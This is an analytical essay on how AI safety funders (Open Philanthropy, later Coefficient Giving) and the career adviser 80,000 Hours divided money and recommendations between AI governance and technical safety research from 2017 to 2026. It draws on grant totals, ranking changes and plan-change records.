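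Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals mix technical and policy work. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* has a policy purpose in its title, but the call is for research on how AI capabilities grow and for better ways to give outside testers access to models. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, covers technical AI governance projects as well as work on law and international coordination. Berger and Oehlsen group evaluations with journalism and public awareness because all of them make AI progress more visible. The funder does not consistently separate governance from technical work, so anyone calculating governance's share of the grants has to decide where to divide them.

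The analyst behind the 68% figure also worried that evaluations would reveal dangerous systems but neither stop anyone from building them nor prompt anyone to act. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that the results could make people more willing to put effort into safeguards. This case for evaluations depends on persuading people. Evaluations received a large share of the technical budget, but the money paid technical researchers to build tests.

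The 68% is probably too high for all of 2024, because two months remained and Open Philanthropy had not yet posted some of the grants it had approved. The $25 million for benchmarks is about half of Berger's later total of roughly $50 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* projected that technical grants for work other than evaluations would fall by 83% between 2022 and 2024, from $62.1 million to $10.8 million. Berger's figures leave about $25 million for such work in 2024, which would be a fall of 60%. If Cotra's narrower estimate for 2022 is the better starting point, this funding hardly fell at all.

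### A shortage of grantmakers

Open Philanthropy's technical program had few staff for years. Daniel Dewey ran it at first, and by 2020 or 2021 it had a team of three under Nick Beckstead, plus half of Asya Bergal's time. All three left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones until both moved to other work. Cotra began making grants in November 2022. In 2023 she was still the only person there who focused mainly on funding technical research, and she postponed an open call for applications because she could not have kept up with them.

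Cotra spent her first months largely assessing people, many of them academics, who had lost their funding when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. The charitable fund, which was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given $18.7 million to named AI safety projects between February and August that year. Part of Open Philanthropy's technical spending therefore replaced another donor's money rather than adding to the field's total.

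According to *New roles on my team*, Cotra's totals for technical grants in 2022 and 2023 were considerably larger than those of the preceding several years, even though fewer people were doing the work after the departures of 2021. A few big grants may account for this. The genealogy dataset lists $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, in 2022, more than two-fifths of Cotra's estimate for that year. One person can handle a grant of that size but cannot read hundreds of applications from unknown researchers, so a shortage of grantmakers can shut out newcomers even while the yearly total goes up.

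Cotra wrote that every team working on catastrophic risks lacked capacity, hers probably most of all. The staffing explanation depends on that difference. She also expected that technical grants could easily double with more staff. She was recruiting at the time, so she had a reason to stress the need. But Berger reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when he admitted that Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2024 had been too slow.

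Berger attributed the delay to the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people and to disappointment with what past technical grants had achieved. The second reason is the clearest sign in the funder's own words that doubts about impact held back technical spending. It partly supports the impact-story explanation, but Berger was describing a judgment about results, not about how clearly researchers could explain their plans.

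Peter Favaloro took over the technical program in late 2024, after a search for a senior outside hire had failed. He agreed that too few grantmakers had held the program back. But when Open Philanthropy looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. The staff shortage may have partly caused the project shortage, because researchers have little reason to write a detailed proposal for a funder with no open call. However, Coefficient Giving later acknowledged that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller multi-donor fund, had been paying for technical safety work before Coefficient Giving expanded its own funding.

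Governance grantmakers had trouble finding projects too. Muehlhauser (lukeprog) wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his team had searched for years for right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risk and had found only a few that met its standard for expected impact. Millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions, were available for such groups. At least in this part of governance, a policy purpose was not enough to win a grant, even when there was money to spend.

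In 2025, Open Philanthropy's technical program published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited work on the danger that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Open Philanthropy planned to spend at least $40 million within a few months, close to its technical total for all of 2024. The call came some months after Favaloro's first hires, as the staffing explanation predicts. But Open Philanthropy had also become more optimistic about technical research by then, so the timing does not show whether the call resulted from a larger staff or a change of mind.

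### Money in 2025 and 2026

Spending then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. It has simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs the active consent of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, it approved $10 million for the project. It still describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. A shortage of grantmakers can evidently persist while spending rises sixfold in two years, so a shortage alone is a poor explanation for the yearly totals.

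The largest new grants mostly fund technical work. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. This is its largest AI safety grant ever and exceeds the combined total of CSET's three grants from 2019 to 2021. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is harder to classify, gets $68 million over three years on the recommendation of Muehlhauser and a colleague. Even if Open Philanthropy once preferred governance because its benefits were easier to explain, technical researchers have since received very large sums.

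The funder bulletin gives rough totals for other donors, as well as a broader estimate for Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
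| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |

None of these totals separates governance from technical work. The bulletin's $400 million adds up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, whereas Coefficient Giving's own $351 million for 2025 is an internal total for a different set of programs. The $49 million difference between them therefore doesn't measure governance funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, allocated $34 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the fund's 89 grantees by their recent work and estimates that about $29 million went to AI, but it doesn't separate policy from technical work. In 2023 the fund allocated $42.3 million across all causes. The 43% governance share for that year is based on a similar amount, $43 million, which seems to consist mainly of Open Philanthropy's grants. Tallinn's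 priorities range from liability laws and limits on AI development to safety specifications for AI systems. If most of his fund's 2023 money went to either policy or technical work, the governance share for the whole field could be quite different.

Public records probably also omit more governance money than technical money. Berger warned that Open Philanthropy's database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally left out donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that they supplied more than $200 million in 2025, out of just over $1 billion for all causes. When a critic suggested that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog) replied that this was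 untrue and singled out his own AI governance team. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy, so Muehlhauser's team recommended that work to other donors. A count based on the public database would leave out most of that work.

### The missing applications

Even a complete list of grants would not show whether funders favored governance, because it would leave out the applicants they rejected. Suppose a funder makes 20 governance grants and 20 technical grants of equal size. If it received 40 governance applications and 200 technical ones, it funded half of the governance applicants and a tenth of the technical applicants. If it received 200 governance applications and 40 technical ones, those rates would be reversed, but the published list of grants would look the same.

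Success rates would help, but they would not settle the question. Technical applicants might fail more often because many are students with little experience or because their budgets are larger, not because their work is harder to connect to a reduction in risk. A useful comparison would match proposals of similar quality and cost that differ in how easily applicants can make that connection. That would require the applications, reviewers' scores and reasons, and a record of how long each proposal waited.

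Much of this evidence may not exist for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications and sometimes helps create an organization it wants to fund. A preference for clear impact stories could therefore affect which people its grantmakers call and which groups they encourage to ask for more money, without producing any rejection letters. Records of rejected proposals would also omit a technical researcher who looked for an open call in 2023, found none and took a job elsewhere.

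## What career advisers recommended

80,000 Hours publishes its recommendations and its reasons for them, so its advice is easier to examine than a funder's choice between two applicants. If the impact-story explanation is right, 80,000 Hours should have moved policy up its lists because the benefits of policy work were easier to explain. It has changed the order at least twice since 2018, and technical research came first for part of that time.

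### Policy careers before there were policies

The record starts with *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours launched in 2017. In it, Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called policy just as important as technical safety research and relatively more neglected, since the number of technical researchers had grown dramatically. He wanted people to start early because good policies could take a long time to put in place, and because some questions would be harder to settle once more people had fixed views and interests to defend. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him soon after the guide came out, in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*.

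Brundage told readers with research experience to study unanswered questions, such as how to avoid an arms race over powerful AI. He said advocacy could wait because there were few good proposals to promote. His advice to readers who preferred government or industry was less specific, because he did not yet know which institutions would matter most. He suggested that they build skills and contacts and rise as high as they could.

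Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. Much of the rest concerned nearer problems, such as driverless cars. He acknowledged that people working on existing problems could be more confident they were doing good, but he recommended the long-term work because it was more neglected and the stakes were larger.

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, an essay from the same period, was more discouraging. It warned that much concrete policy work could not begin until researchers made progress on basic strategic questions, so most people, however talented, would struggle to contribute directly in the near term. It recommended that they get into influential positions and wait for clearer directions.

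Around the end of 2021, 80,000 Hours still described research posts as scarce. It thought that, until recently, researchers had found the field very hard to enter unless they could quickly become one of its top 30 or so people. It thought government and politics had room for perhaps hundreds, but advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning instead of pushing a specific proposal.

80,000 Hours' *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018) listed AI policy and strategy first among ten "priority paths" and technical safety research second. In a summary posted that September, 80,000 Hours did not call the numbered list a ranking, but described a method in which readers choose a few pressing problems, work out what is holding up progress on each, and look for careers that would help. By that method, a field can come first because hardly anyone works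 in it, even if nobody can say exactly what the next hundred recruits would achieve.

80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* (2019) argued that the US government might play a key role in AI development, that individuals could have a large effect inside it, that it lacked people with AI skills, and that government work was a good career option anyway. For the article, 80,000 Hours talked to three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers, among others.

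In the July 2023 revision, 80,000 Hours illustrates how much influence an official might have by dividing the discretionary federal budget by the number of officials at each level. This gives about $700,000 for each federal employee, $142 million for each of the 12,000 most senior officials, and $425 million for each of the 4,000 political appointees among them. 80,000 Hours treats these as rough upper bounds, because several people in a chain of command cannot all control the same dollar. The figures for senior officials also imply a budget of about $1.7 trillion, but the stated budget is $1.2 trillion, which would give $300 million for each appointee.

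Of all the early advice, this comes closest to a ready-made theory of impact, and a student could repeat it in a sentence. But it covers only how a person might gain influence, not which policy to support or how that would reduce the risk from AI. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours, which had not been able to check their examples, that they had more often helped by stopping harmful policies than by making remarkably good things happen.

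### Technical research moves to the top

By April 2022, technical research had overtaken policy in 80,000 Hours' advice. Its *Starter guide* (2022) ranks ten paths "roughly in terms of impact" for a reader equally suited to all of them, and puts technical safety research first and long-term AI policy second. Governance grants in the genealogy dataset nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, so funding and career advice did not shift together.

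80,000 Hours also told readers to develop a theory of change when looking for the best solution to a problem, which gives some support to the claim that advisers reward having one. This was one of five methods it listed, which also included roughly estimating progress per year and looking for a field's bottleneck. Like Open Philanthropy, it favored hits-based bets, which it expected to lead people toward research, movement building, policy change or advocacy. It put technical research first in the same guide, so asking for a theory of change evidently did not have to favor policy.

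80,000 Hours treated its ranking of career paths as tentative. It warned that it was rarely more than about 70% confident in its answers and that its positions often changed every couple of years. It also thought the best jobs in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most jobs in a higher-ranked one.

After ChatGPT's release, 80,000 Hours encouraged more people to enter governance but conceded that there was "no roadmap". It cited Muehlhauser's list of policies and the survey by Schuett and colleagues as signs that people might be starting to agree, but it saw few concrete proposals that a government could adopt. Several experts had warned that much governance research might prove useless. 80,000 Hours still advised people early in their careers to build skills, contacts and credentials instead of aiming for a particular job.

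### Nine reasons for putting governance first

In late August 2024, 80,000 Hours changed the order again, moving AI governance and policy to first place and technical safety research to second. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the change.

| Kind of reason | What 80,000 Hours argued |
|---|---|
| More vacancies and readier governments | Many more governance jobs had opened, and governments seemed readier to act. |
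| Changed views of the risk | Governance also addresses dangers other than misalignment. Humanity may need extra time to develop safety measures. Even a technical breakthrough would need policies to ensure that developers used it consistently. |
| Neglectedness | Governance was the less developed field. Industry was pushing back against safety policy, so sensible proposals might need more advocates. |
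| Ease of stating impact | None directly. |
| No clear fit | Experts were increasingly excited about technical AI governance. Many technically skilled people were choosing governance. Governance posts inside AI companies could be critical. |

The risk-based case for governance was partly that it could address a wider range of dangers than technical research. Technical research on misaligned systems may not stop people from using AI to make bioweapons or to keep a dictatorship in power indefinitely. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that dangers other than misalignment made up most of the potential bad outcomes. Anyone who believed that would have a reason to favor governance even if its theory of impact were harder to explain.

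Of the reasons listed, the experts' enthusiasm for technical AI governance comes closest to ease of explanation, because 80,000 Hours gave specific examples of the work, such as norms for testing models for dangerous capabilities. An engineer who builds such a test can name the regulator or company that will use it. The list doesn't include ease of explanation itself, but that is little evidence that it had no influence, since no adviser would recommend a career on that ground. A clear explanation would influence advisers earlier, by making the benefits seem larger or more certain.

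AI governance work may have become easier to picture by 2024, largely because officials had started doing it. 80,000 Hours recalled that when it first recommended governance, the work mostly meant researching nascent ideas. By 2024, it said, the field had "lots of concrete ideas", such as requiring companies to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. It also pointed to steps governments had already taken, including export controls on AI hardware and the European Union's AI Act.

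80,000 Hours reported that people with technical skills were already choosing governance and that they expected to make a bigger difference there. This is good evidence that some people switched, and that they did so because of their beliefs about impact. The ranking cannot have influenced them because it did not exist yet, but earlier advice from 80,000 Hours may have.

80,000 Hours still considered technical research extremely valuable and easily the best option for many people suited to it, and it did not tell everyone to switch to policy. A doctoral student in machine learning who saw only the new ranking might have found reason to abandon safety research, but the full announcement gave little reason to do so.

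### Advice for a less interested government

In 2025, 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to advanced AI because it thought that by 2030 companies could plausibly develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It published a new guide to US policy careers that November. Official interest in AI safety had fallen by then, which made it hard to repeat the 2024 argument that governments were poised to act.

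80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* instead tells readers to prepare for "policy windows", moments when an issue suddenly becomes urgent to politicians. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. Someone who takes up an issue only when the window opens may be too late to have much effect. Like Muehlhauser's advice to build credibility first, this argument does not depend on current government interest, so recruiters can use it in any year.

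80,000 Hours gave more specific advice on choosing an issue. It advised readers to start with the danger that worries them most, work back to a policy that might reduce it, and then find an institution with the power to act. For example, someone worried about AI systems taking over might push for mandatory safety evaluations or public funding for research on making systems more secure.

A first policy job might have nothing to do with AI. A congressional intern will probably spend much of the time answering phones, but may gain contacts and knowledge that help later. 80,000 Hours suggested quicker routes, such as a short master's degree, a fellowship or a congressional staff job, for people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years.

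### Key bottlenecks in 2026

By mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* had no numbered order. It listed more than 20 paths and marked six as a "key bottleneck": AI safety fieldbuilding, grantmaking, biosecurity, US electoral politics, scaling organizations, and technical governance. Technical safety research did not get the label, but neither did AI policy research, policy work in the US government, or AI safety advocacy. In a review on *Narrations*, 80,000 Hours' podcast of its articles, Aaron Gertler suggests that recruiting and training other people may have more impact than research or policy.

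80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* makes the most direct appeal to technical people, recommending the career path to them "even if they hadn't been considering governance as an option". Its main reason is that there are far more open jobs than qualified people. It introduces the path with an example from October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Nvidia soon had a new chip for Chinese customers, with one specification changed just enough to stay under the limit. Readers can easily see how someone who understood chips might have helped officials write a better rule, so the example could plausibly draw engineers into policy.

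80,000 Hours says one drawback of governance work is that it pays much less than industry does for the same skills, so the organization apparently expects some of these engineers to come from ordinary technology jobs rather than safety research. However, research posts in technical governance require many of the same skills as safety research, so the two must compete for some of the same people.

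Other 2026 reviews emphasize that the benefits of policy work are uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that even people who helped enact a policy can find it hard to know whether it did any good. For example, Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly addressed prescriptions, and deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally produced fentanyl spread. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* similarly warns that governance researchers at AI companies may end up helping to advance AI capabilities.

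80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* rates advocacy as "sometimes recommended", while government policy work gets "recommended". Advocates perhaps have the most direct route to a new law, so an adviser who favored direct impact would probably have rated advocacy higher. The lower rating partly reflects how much the work depends on personal fit.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* advises future grantmakers to ask whether an applicant's ideas are sensible and have a clear theory of change. In some jobs, grantmakers must also make an especially clear case to donors, who usually know less about the field. This supports the claim that clear explanations attract money, but 80,000 Hours gives the same advice for technical and governance grants.

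### One funder behind the advice

At the end of its 2024 announcement, 80,000 Hours linked to a post in which Open Philanthropy described the kinds of governance staff it would like to see. A footnote to the link disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was still its primary funder in 2026.

Funders can influence career advice without giving orders. Advisers may hesitate to contradict their main funder. Funders can also tell advisers which workers they are short of. For example, 80,000 Hours decided to write its review of grantmaking because several funders had said they were worried about finding enough grantmakers.

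Funders can also influence career advice less visibly, through the job market. Most organizations on 80,000 Hours' job board rely largely on grants. When a funder pays for more governance posts, it adds to the vacancies that 80,000 Hours can cite as a reason to recommend governance. The recommendation may be sensible, since the jobs are real and need filling, but it partly results from the funder's earlier choice. Governments and AI companies were also hiring, so grants can explain only some of the increase that 80,000 Hours reported in 2024.

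Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a funder influenced an adviser or the two simply agreed. A funder naturally supports an adviser that already shares its priorities, and both may well reach the same conclusion by listening to the same experts. 80,000 Hours says its purpose is to solve the most pressing "skill bottlenecks". If governance organizations could not find enough staff, an adviser with that purpose would have recommended governance careers regardless of its funders.

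80,000 Hours' advice sometimes diverged from Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, which is some evidence that the adviser did not simply follow the funder's money. In 2022, 80,000 Hours put technical research first while governance grants were rising. In 2026, it did not mark technical research as a key bottleneck, although Coefficient Giving was making its largest AI safety grant ever to a technical organization. The comparison is rough because advice concerns what one more person can add, whereas grants concern what more money can add. A funder might even want an adviser to send people wherever its own grants had not attracted enough of them.

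A second career adviser would be a better check only if it had a different funder from the first. Coefficient Giving has run an open call for work on "Effective Careers" and planned to expand its program on effective giving and careers in 2026. Agreement among several advisers might therefore trace back to one donor.

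## What advised people did

In 2018, 80,000 Hours was testing a specialist advising service for AI policy and became more selective about recommending technical research. It also kept records of what its readers did next, which are a good place to check whether career advice moved people from technical research toward policy.

### How 80,000 Hours scored a career change

80,000 Hours counted a reported plan change only if the person expected to have more impact as a result. Staff then gave the change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, based on how likely the person was to make it anyway and how much it raised their impact. 80,000 Hours (2019) gave examples of each score in an appendix to its 2018 review.

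| Points | Typical examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge to donate part of one's income; switching to a more useful degree subject |
| 10 | Starting an entry-level policy job aimed at a pressing problem; starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; managing an effective altruism nonprofit |
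| 1,000 | A change similar to those worth 100 points, but with roughly ten times the impact |

A 10-point change often meant that someone had about a 10% chance of succeeding at a 100-point change. 80,000 Hours gave 10 points both to entry-level policy jobs and to graduate school aimed at AI safety, treating them as roughly equal. But the categories are so broad that staff could have thought the policy job two or three times as valuable and still given both 10 points.

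The scale may have favored policy because of when it awarded points. 80,000 Hours usually wanted evidence that a person had followed through before it awarded 100 points, and a doctorate in machine learning takes years. In its *Annual review December 2017* (2017), 80,000 Hours estimated that 40% of the people behind that year's larger plan changes were already having an impact, down from 72% in 2016, because so many were now in graduate school preparing for research. An institute can hire a policy researcher in less time than a doctorate takes, so the yearly totals probably gave technical recruits too little credit at first.

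The scores also depended on 80,000 Hours' own priorities. According to its main 2018 review, a successful move into one of its priority paths generally earned at least 10 points if 80,000 Hours' help had been important (80,000 Hours, 2019). It first listed these paths explicitly in 2017 and included AI policy and strategy, which it had focused on less before. Once policy was on the list, helping someone into a policy career raised 80,000 Hours' measured impact, so the points are not independent evidence that policy was a good recommendation.

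It was also hard to assign credit for a career change. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Sally, who changes careers after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both groups, each can claim the full value of the change. A reader of 80,000 Hours' summary of its annual review (80,000 Hours 2017) objected that it should count only how much better its recruit was than the next-best candidate. 80,000 Hours replied that it tried to consider what would have happened otherwise, and that organizations short of talent gained a lot from one more recruit even if they could have hired someone else.

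A few people dominated the totals. In 2018, 80,000 Hours recorded 487 one-point changes, 38 ten-point changes and ten 100-point changes. The ten 100-point changes accounted for more than half of the year's 1,713 points. If two of those ten people had chosen technical research instead of policy, policy's share of the ten would have been 20 percentage points lower.

### A policy specialist and a higher bar for research

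Technical research was a more common destination than policy in 2017. 80,000 Hours called technical research the largest focus of that year's work and counted more than 15 graduate students aiming for technical safety research because of its help. It described five recruits to AI policy and strategy.

More than half of the people who changed their plans to pursue technical research had a similar history. They were typically in their early or mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew of effective altruism but weren't active in it. They found 80,000 Hours' material on AI safety much more concrete about next steps than other sources, decided they might be suited to the work, and applied for advice. Having a clear path may therefore have attracted people to technical research rather than policy in 2017.

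Late that year, 80,000 Hours hired Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, to work full-time on AI policy. His job was to fill the most pressing shortages in a field that 80,000 Hours considered important and neglected. By the end of 2018, the specialist service had advised 46 people, about a fifth of the roughly 220 people 80,000 Hours advised that year. 80,000 Hours had no specialist adviser for technical research, although it considered hiring one.

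80,000 Hours concluded that it was too early to tell whether its specialist or regular advising worked better. It reported that both produced about 0.3 points per hour in 2018. With revised weights, which counted a 100-point change as 150, it got 0.7 for specialist advising and 0.4 for regular advising. The two specialist figures are inconsistent, because the new weights could raise a total by at most half unless it included a 1,000-point change, and 80,000 Hours recorded none in 2018.

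Bowerman also surveyed 134 people in the effective altruism community about what kept them from entering AI policy. Above all, they knew too little about the specific options open to them, and after that they lacked qualifications and money. Bowerman wrote 80,000 Hours' 2019 article on US AI policy careers in response.

The survey suggests that people needed to know which jobs existed and how to get them. This is different from needing an explanation of how the work would reduce risk, which some respondents may have already accepted. The survey also doesn't show whether these obstacles were specific to policy, since people considering technical research might have named the same ones. 80,000 Hours later judged the survey only moderately useful and thought the time might have been better spent interviewing experts.

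80,000 Hours also had trouble presenting AI policy to the public. Whenever it wanted to write about the subject, it ran into controversy over how the community should frame it, so it published less than it had expected. The experience made it wary of investing heavily in a career path before someone had framed it clearly. This supports the claim that advisers prefer work they can explain, though here policy was the work that was hard to explain. But the disagreements may have been about tone or political sensitivity rather than how policy work reduces risk.

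Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours raised its bar for who should pursue technical research. In early 2018, some key people in AI safety told it that anyone pursuing this career should be able to get into one of the world's top three or so doctoral programs in machine learning. 80,000 Hours used the top ten in its published career review but remained unsure. Fewer people then changed their career plans to technical research, which 80,000 Hours attributed to the higher bar.

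This is direct evidence that advice changed the mix of careers. 80,000 Hours changed its recommendation, fewer people reported moving into the field, and 80,000 Hours itself connected the two. The evidence would be stronger if other plan changes had held steady, but the number of new 10-point changes of all kinds fell from 50 to 38, probably in part because staff had become stricter about awarding 10 points. 80,000 Hours (2020) concluded that it had produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, when rapid growth in its audience may have given it a one-time boost. Part of the fall in technical research could reflect that general decline. The higher bar for technical research may also have affected the scoring, since staff who doubted that a student could succeed in research would presumably give the student's plans fewer points.

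80,000 Hours raised the bar for research because of what experts said about the ability it required, so the higher bar does not show that there was a better explanation of how policy work would have an impact. The belief that only exceptional students will contribute concerns impact, but it has little to do with how easily a researcher can explain her work. A student who could explain perfectly clearly how interpretability would prevent a catastrophe would still have fallen short if no leading program was likely to admit her.

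80,000 Hours did not report where people who fell below the new standard went instead, though some may have chosen policy. It was not confident enough in that standard to tell the people it had advised in 2017 to change course. It was reassured that graduate study in machine learning was also good preparation for AI policy, engineering or earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). It had also learned that studying machine learning and working at an AI company might be a good way into policy. By 2018, its advice therefore included a route from technical training to policy, but mainly as a fallback for people who might not succeed in research.

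### Where the policy recruits came from

80,000 Hours published seven case histories with its 2018 review, three in the review itself and four in the appendix.

| Person | Before | Moved into | Without 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen O'Keefe | Law student | AI policy research | Probably not in AI policy |
| Michael Page | Lawyer, earning to give | Nonprofit management, then AI policy | Would have left law about two years later |
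| Caleb W. | Policy adviser in the New Zealand government | Security studies degree in the United States | More likely than not, a degree or government work in New Zealand |
| Carina Prunkl | Philosopher of physics | AI ethics and governance | No estimate given |
| Zac Kenton | Doctoral student in theoretical physics | Technical AI safety | No estimate given |
| Cassidy | Medical doctor | Research on biological risks | Would have switched at least several years later |
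| Habiba Islam | Barrister by training, then consultant | Administration at two Oxford research institutes | Unlikely to have considered the job |

When O'Keefe applied for advice in 2017, they expected either to become a corporate lawyer to donate, or to specialize in prison or environmental law. Peter McIntyre, an adviser, suggested AI policy and introduced them to people in the field. That led to an internship and then a job offer from the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. By the time of the review, O'Keefe was working there part-time and intended to join OpenAI as a policy researcher after finishing a law degree at Harvard.

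Page gave up earning to give in law after reading an 80,000 Hours article on talent shortages. He first took a non-policy job as a manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he helped restructure. He then advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before joining CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy's largest governance grants supported. The advice explains why he left law better than why he chose AI policy.

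None of O'Keefe, Page and Caleb W. left technical safety research, and none seems to have been planning to enter it. Caleb W. was already in government and committed to reducing existential risk. Prunkl comes closest to a loss for technical research, because she was a philosopher of quantum mechanics and might have had the mathematical background for it, but she had been planning an academic career in her own subject. Kenton, who also had a background in physics, chose technical safety after reading 80,000 Hours' career guide. His adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning.

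In the published cases, 80,000 Hours brought new people into AI governance mostly from law and government, rather than from technical safety research. The five policy recruits in the 2017 review fit this pattern as far as 80,000 Hours described them. Two already worked in government, and two decided to take doctorates, one in law and one in political science.

Nine policy recruits are too few to rule out diversion, and 80,000 Hours chose which histories to publish. It would have had little incentive to include a promising safety researcher who had left for policy and regretted it. In 2018, 80,000 Hours began formally recording cases in which it thought it had reduced someone's impact. It had found five and suspected there were more, but it withheld the details to protect the identities of those involved.

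Research training programs could supply better evidence. Prunkl and Cassidy both joined the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme, where one worked on AI governance and the other on biological risks. Both came from outside AI safety, so neither case shows whether technical safety researchers were diverted into policy. Alumni of MATS, a program that matches aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, would be more informative, because most of them had already chosen technical research. If one of them later took a policy job, technical safety would have lost someone it had trained, though that person might have moved because they couldn't find a research post, not because they found policy more convincing.

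### More advice and fewer details after 2018

The number of advising calls rose from 284 in 2020 to 1,507 in 2023, then fell to 1,317 in 2024. Applications grew faster, from 909 to 9,444 over the same four years. 80,000 Hours (2025) did not divide the calls by career path in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, so the growth could have favored policy, technical research or neither. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the newer figures imply a fivefold rise between 2020 and 2022, whereas 80,000 Hours had earlier reported a threefold rise. It has changed how it tracks some of its metrics.

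80,000 Hours also replaced the points system. One new measure was the "criteria-based plan change", a new job or course of study that the person had at least a 30% chance of not taking without 80,000 Hours' help. The test is lenient because someone who was 70% likely to take the same job anyway still qualifies. 80,000 Hours reported 188 such changes in 2020 and a net gain of 11 "top plan changes", but these totals combine all career paths.

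In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the new criteria. Staff found 19 of the cases especially impressive. Like the 2020 totals, these figures cover every problem 80,000 Hours works on, so they don't show how many people chose AI policy.

Respondents to the same survey also chose which problems they considered the most pressing. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, 59% chose AI safety and AI policy, which the survey combined in one option. The result therefore can't show whether readers lost faith in technical research and turned to policy.

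80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. It also published a breakdown of the board's placements from 2018 to 2024 by organization, but this is only a rough guide to the kind of work people do, because a company such as OpenAI hires both policy staff and technical researchers. In 2023, it resumed searching for candidates on behalf of employers. By mid-2025 it had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements it had helped bring about.

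The success stories published by 80,000 Hours do not suggest a one-sided push toward policy. Between 2023 and mid-2025, it added stories to its website about five people who changed their career plans, including the technical safety researchers Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez.

In a discussion about fundraising, 80,000 Hours said that much of its impact data contains people's personal details or comes from analyses that it can't share. This is a good reason to withhold case histories, but a weaker one to withhold a count of how many people in more than 1,300 calls were considering technical research, how many were considering policy, and what they did a year later.

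Such a count would miss people who changed careers without speaking to an adviser. In 2018, 21 of the 39 people who reported a 10-point change named 80,000 Hours' online research as the most important cause, and 12 named one-on-one advice. Of the 13 people with 100-point changes in 2017 and 2018, five credited advising and two credited online research. The online research may therefore have reached more people, while advising may have mattered more for the largest changes.

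### Who answered, and compared with whom

Most of this evidence depends on people's own accounts of why they changed careers. Someone may sincerely credit the last article they read before deciding, even if friends had been urging the same move for years. People may also exaggerate an adviser's influence out of gratitude, especially when 80,000 Hours staff ask the questions.

The 2022 user survey also drew a sample favorable to 80,000 Hours. The organization promoted the survey through its own newsletter, podcast and website, as well as effective altruism groups and social media. It emailed people it had advised and others who had told staff that it helped them. It also emailed some applicants it had turned down, but readers who had lost interest after a discouraging article were unlikely to see the survey.

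Surveys of the wider effective altruism community only partly solve this problem. 80,000 Hours cited one from 2018 in which 25% of the people who had joined that year first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% of those who joined in 2016. In the 2024 survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved, and 34% listed it among the largest influences on their ability to do good. These figures show how widely its advice could spread, but they don't distinguish people drawn to policy from people drawn to machine learning.

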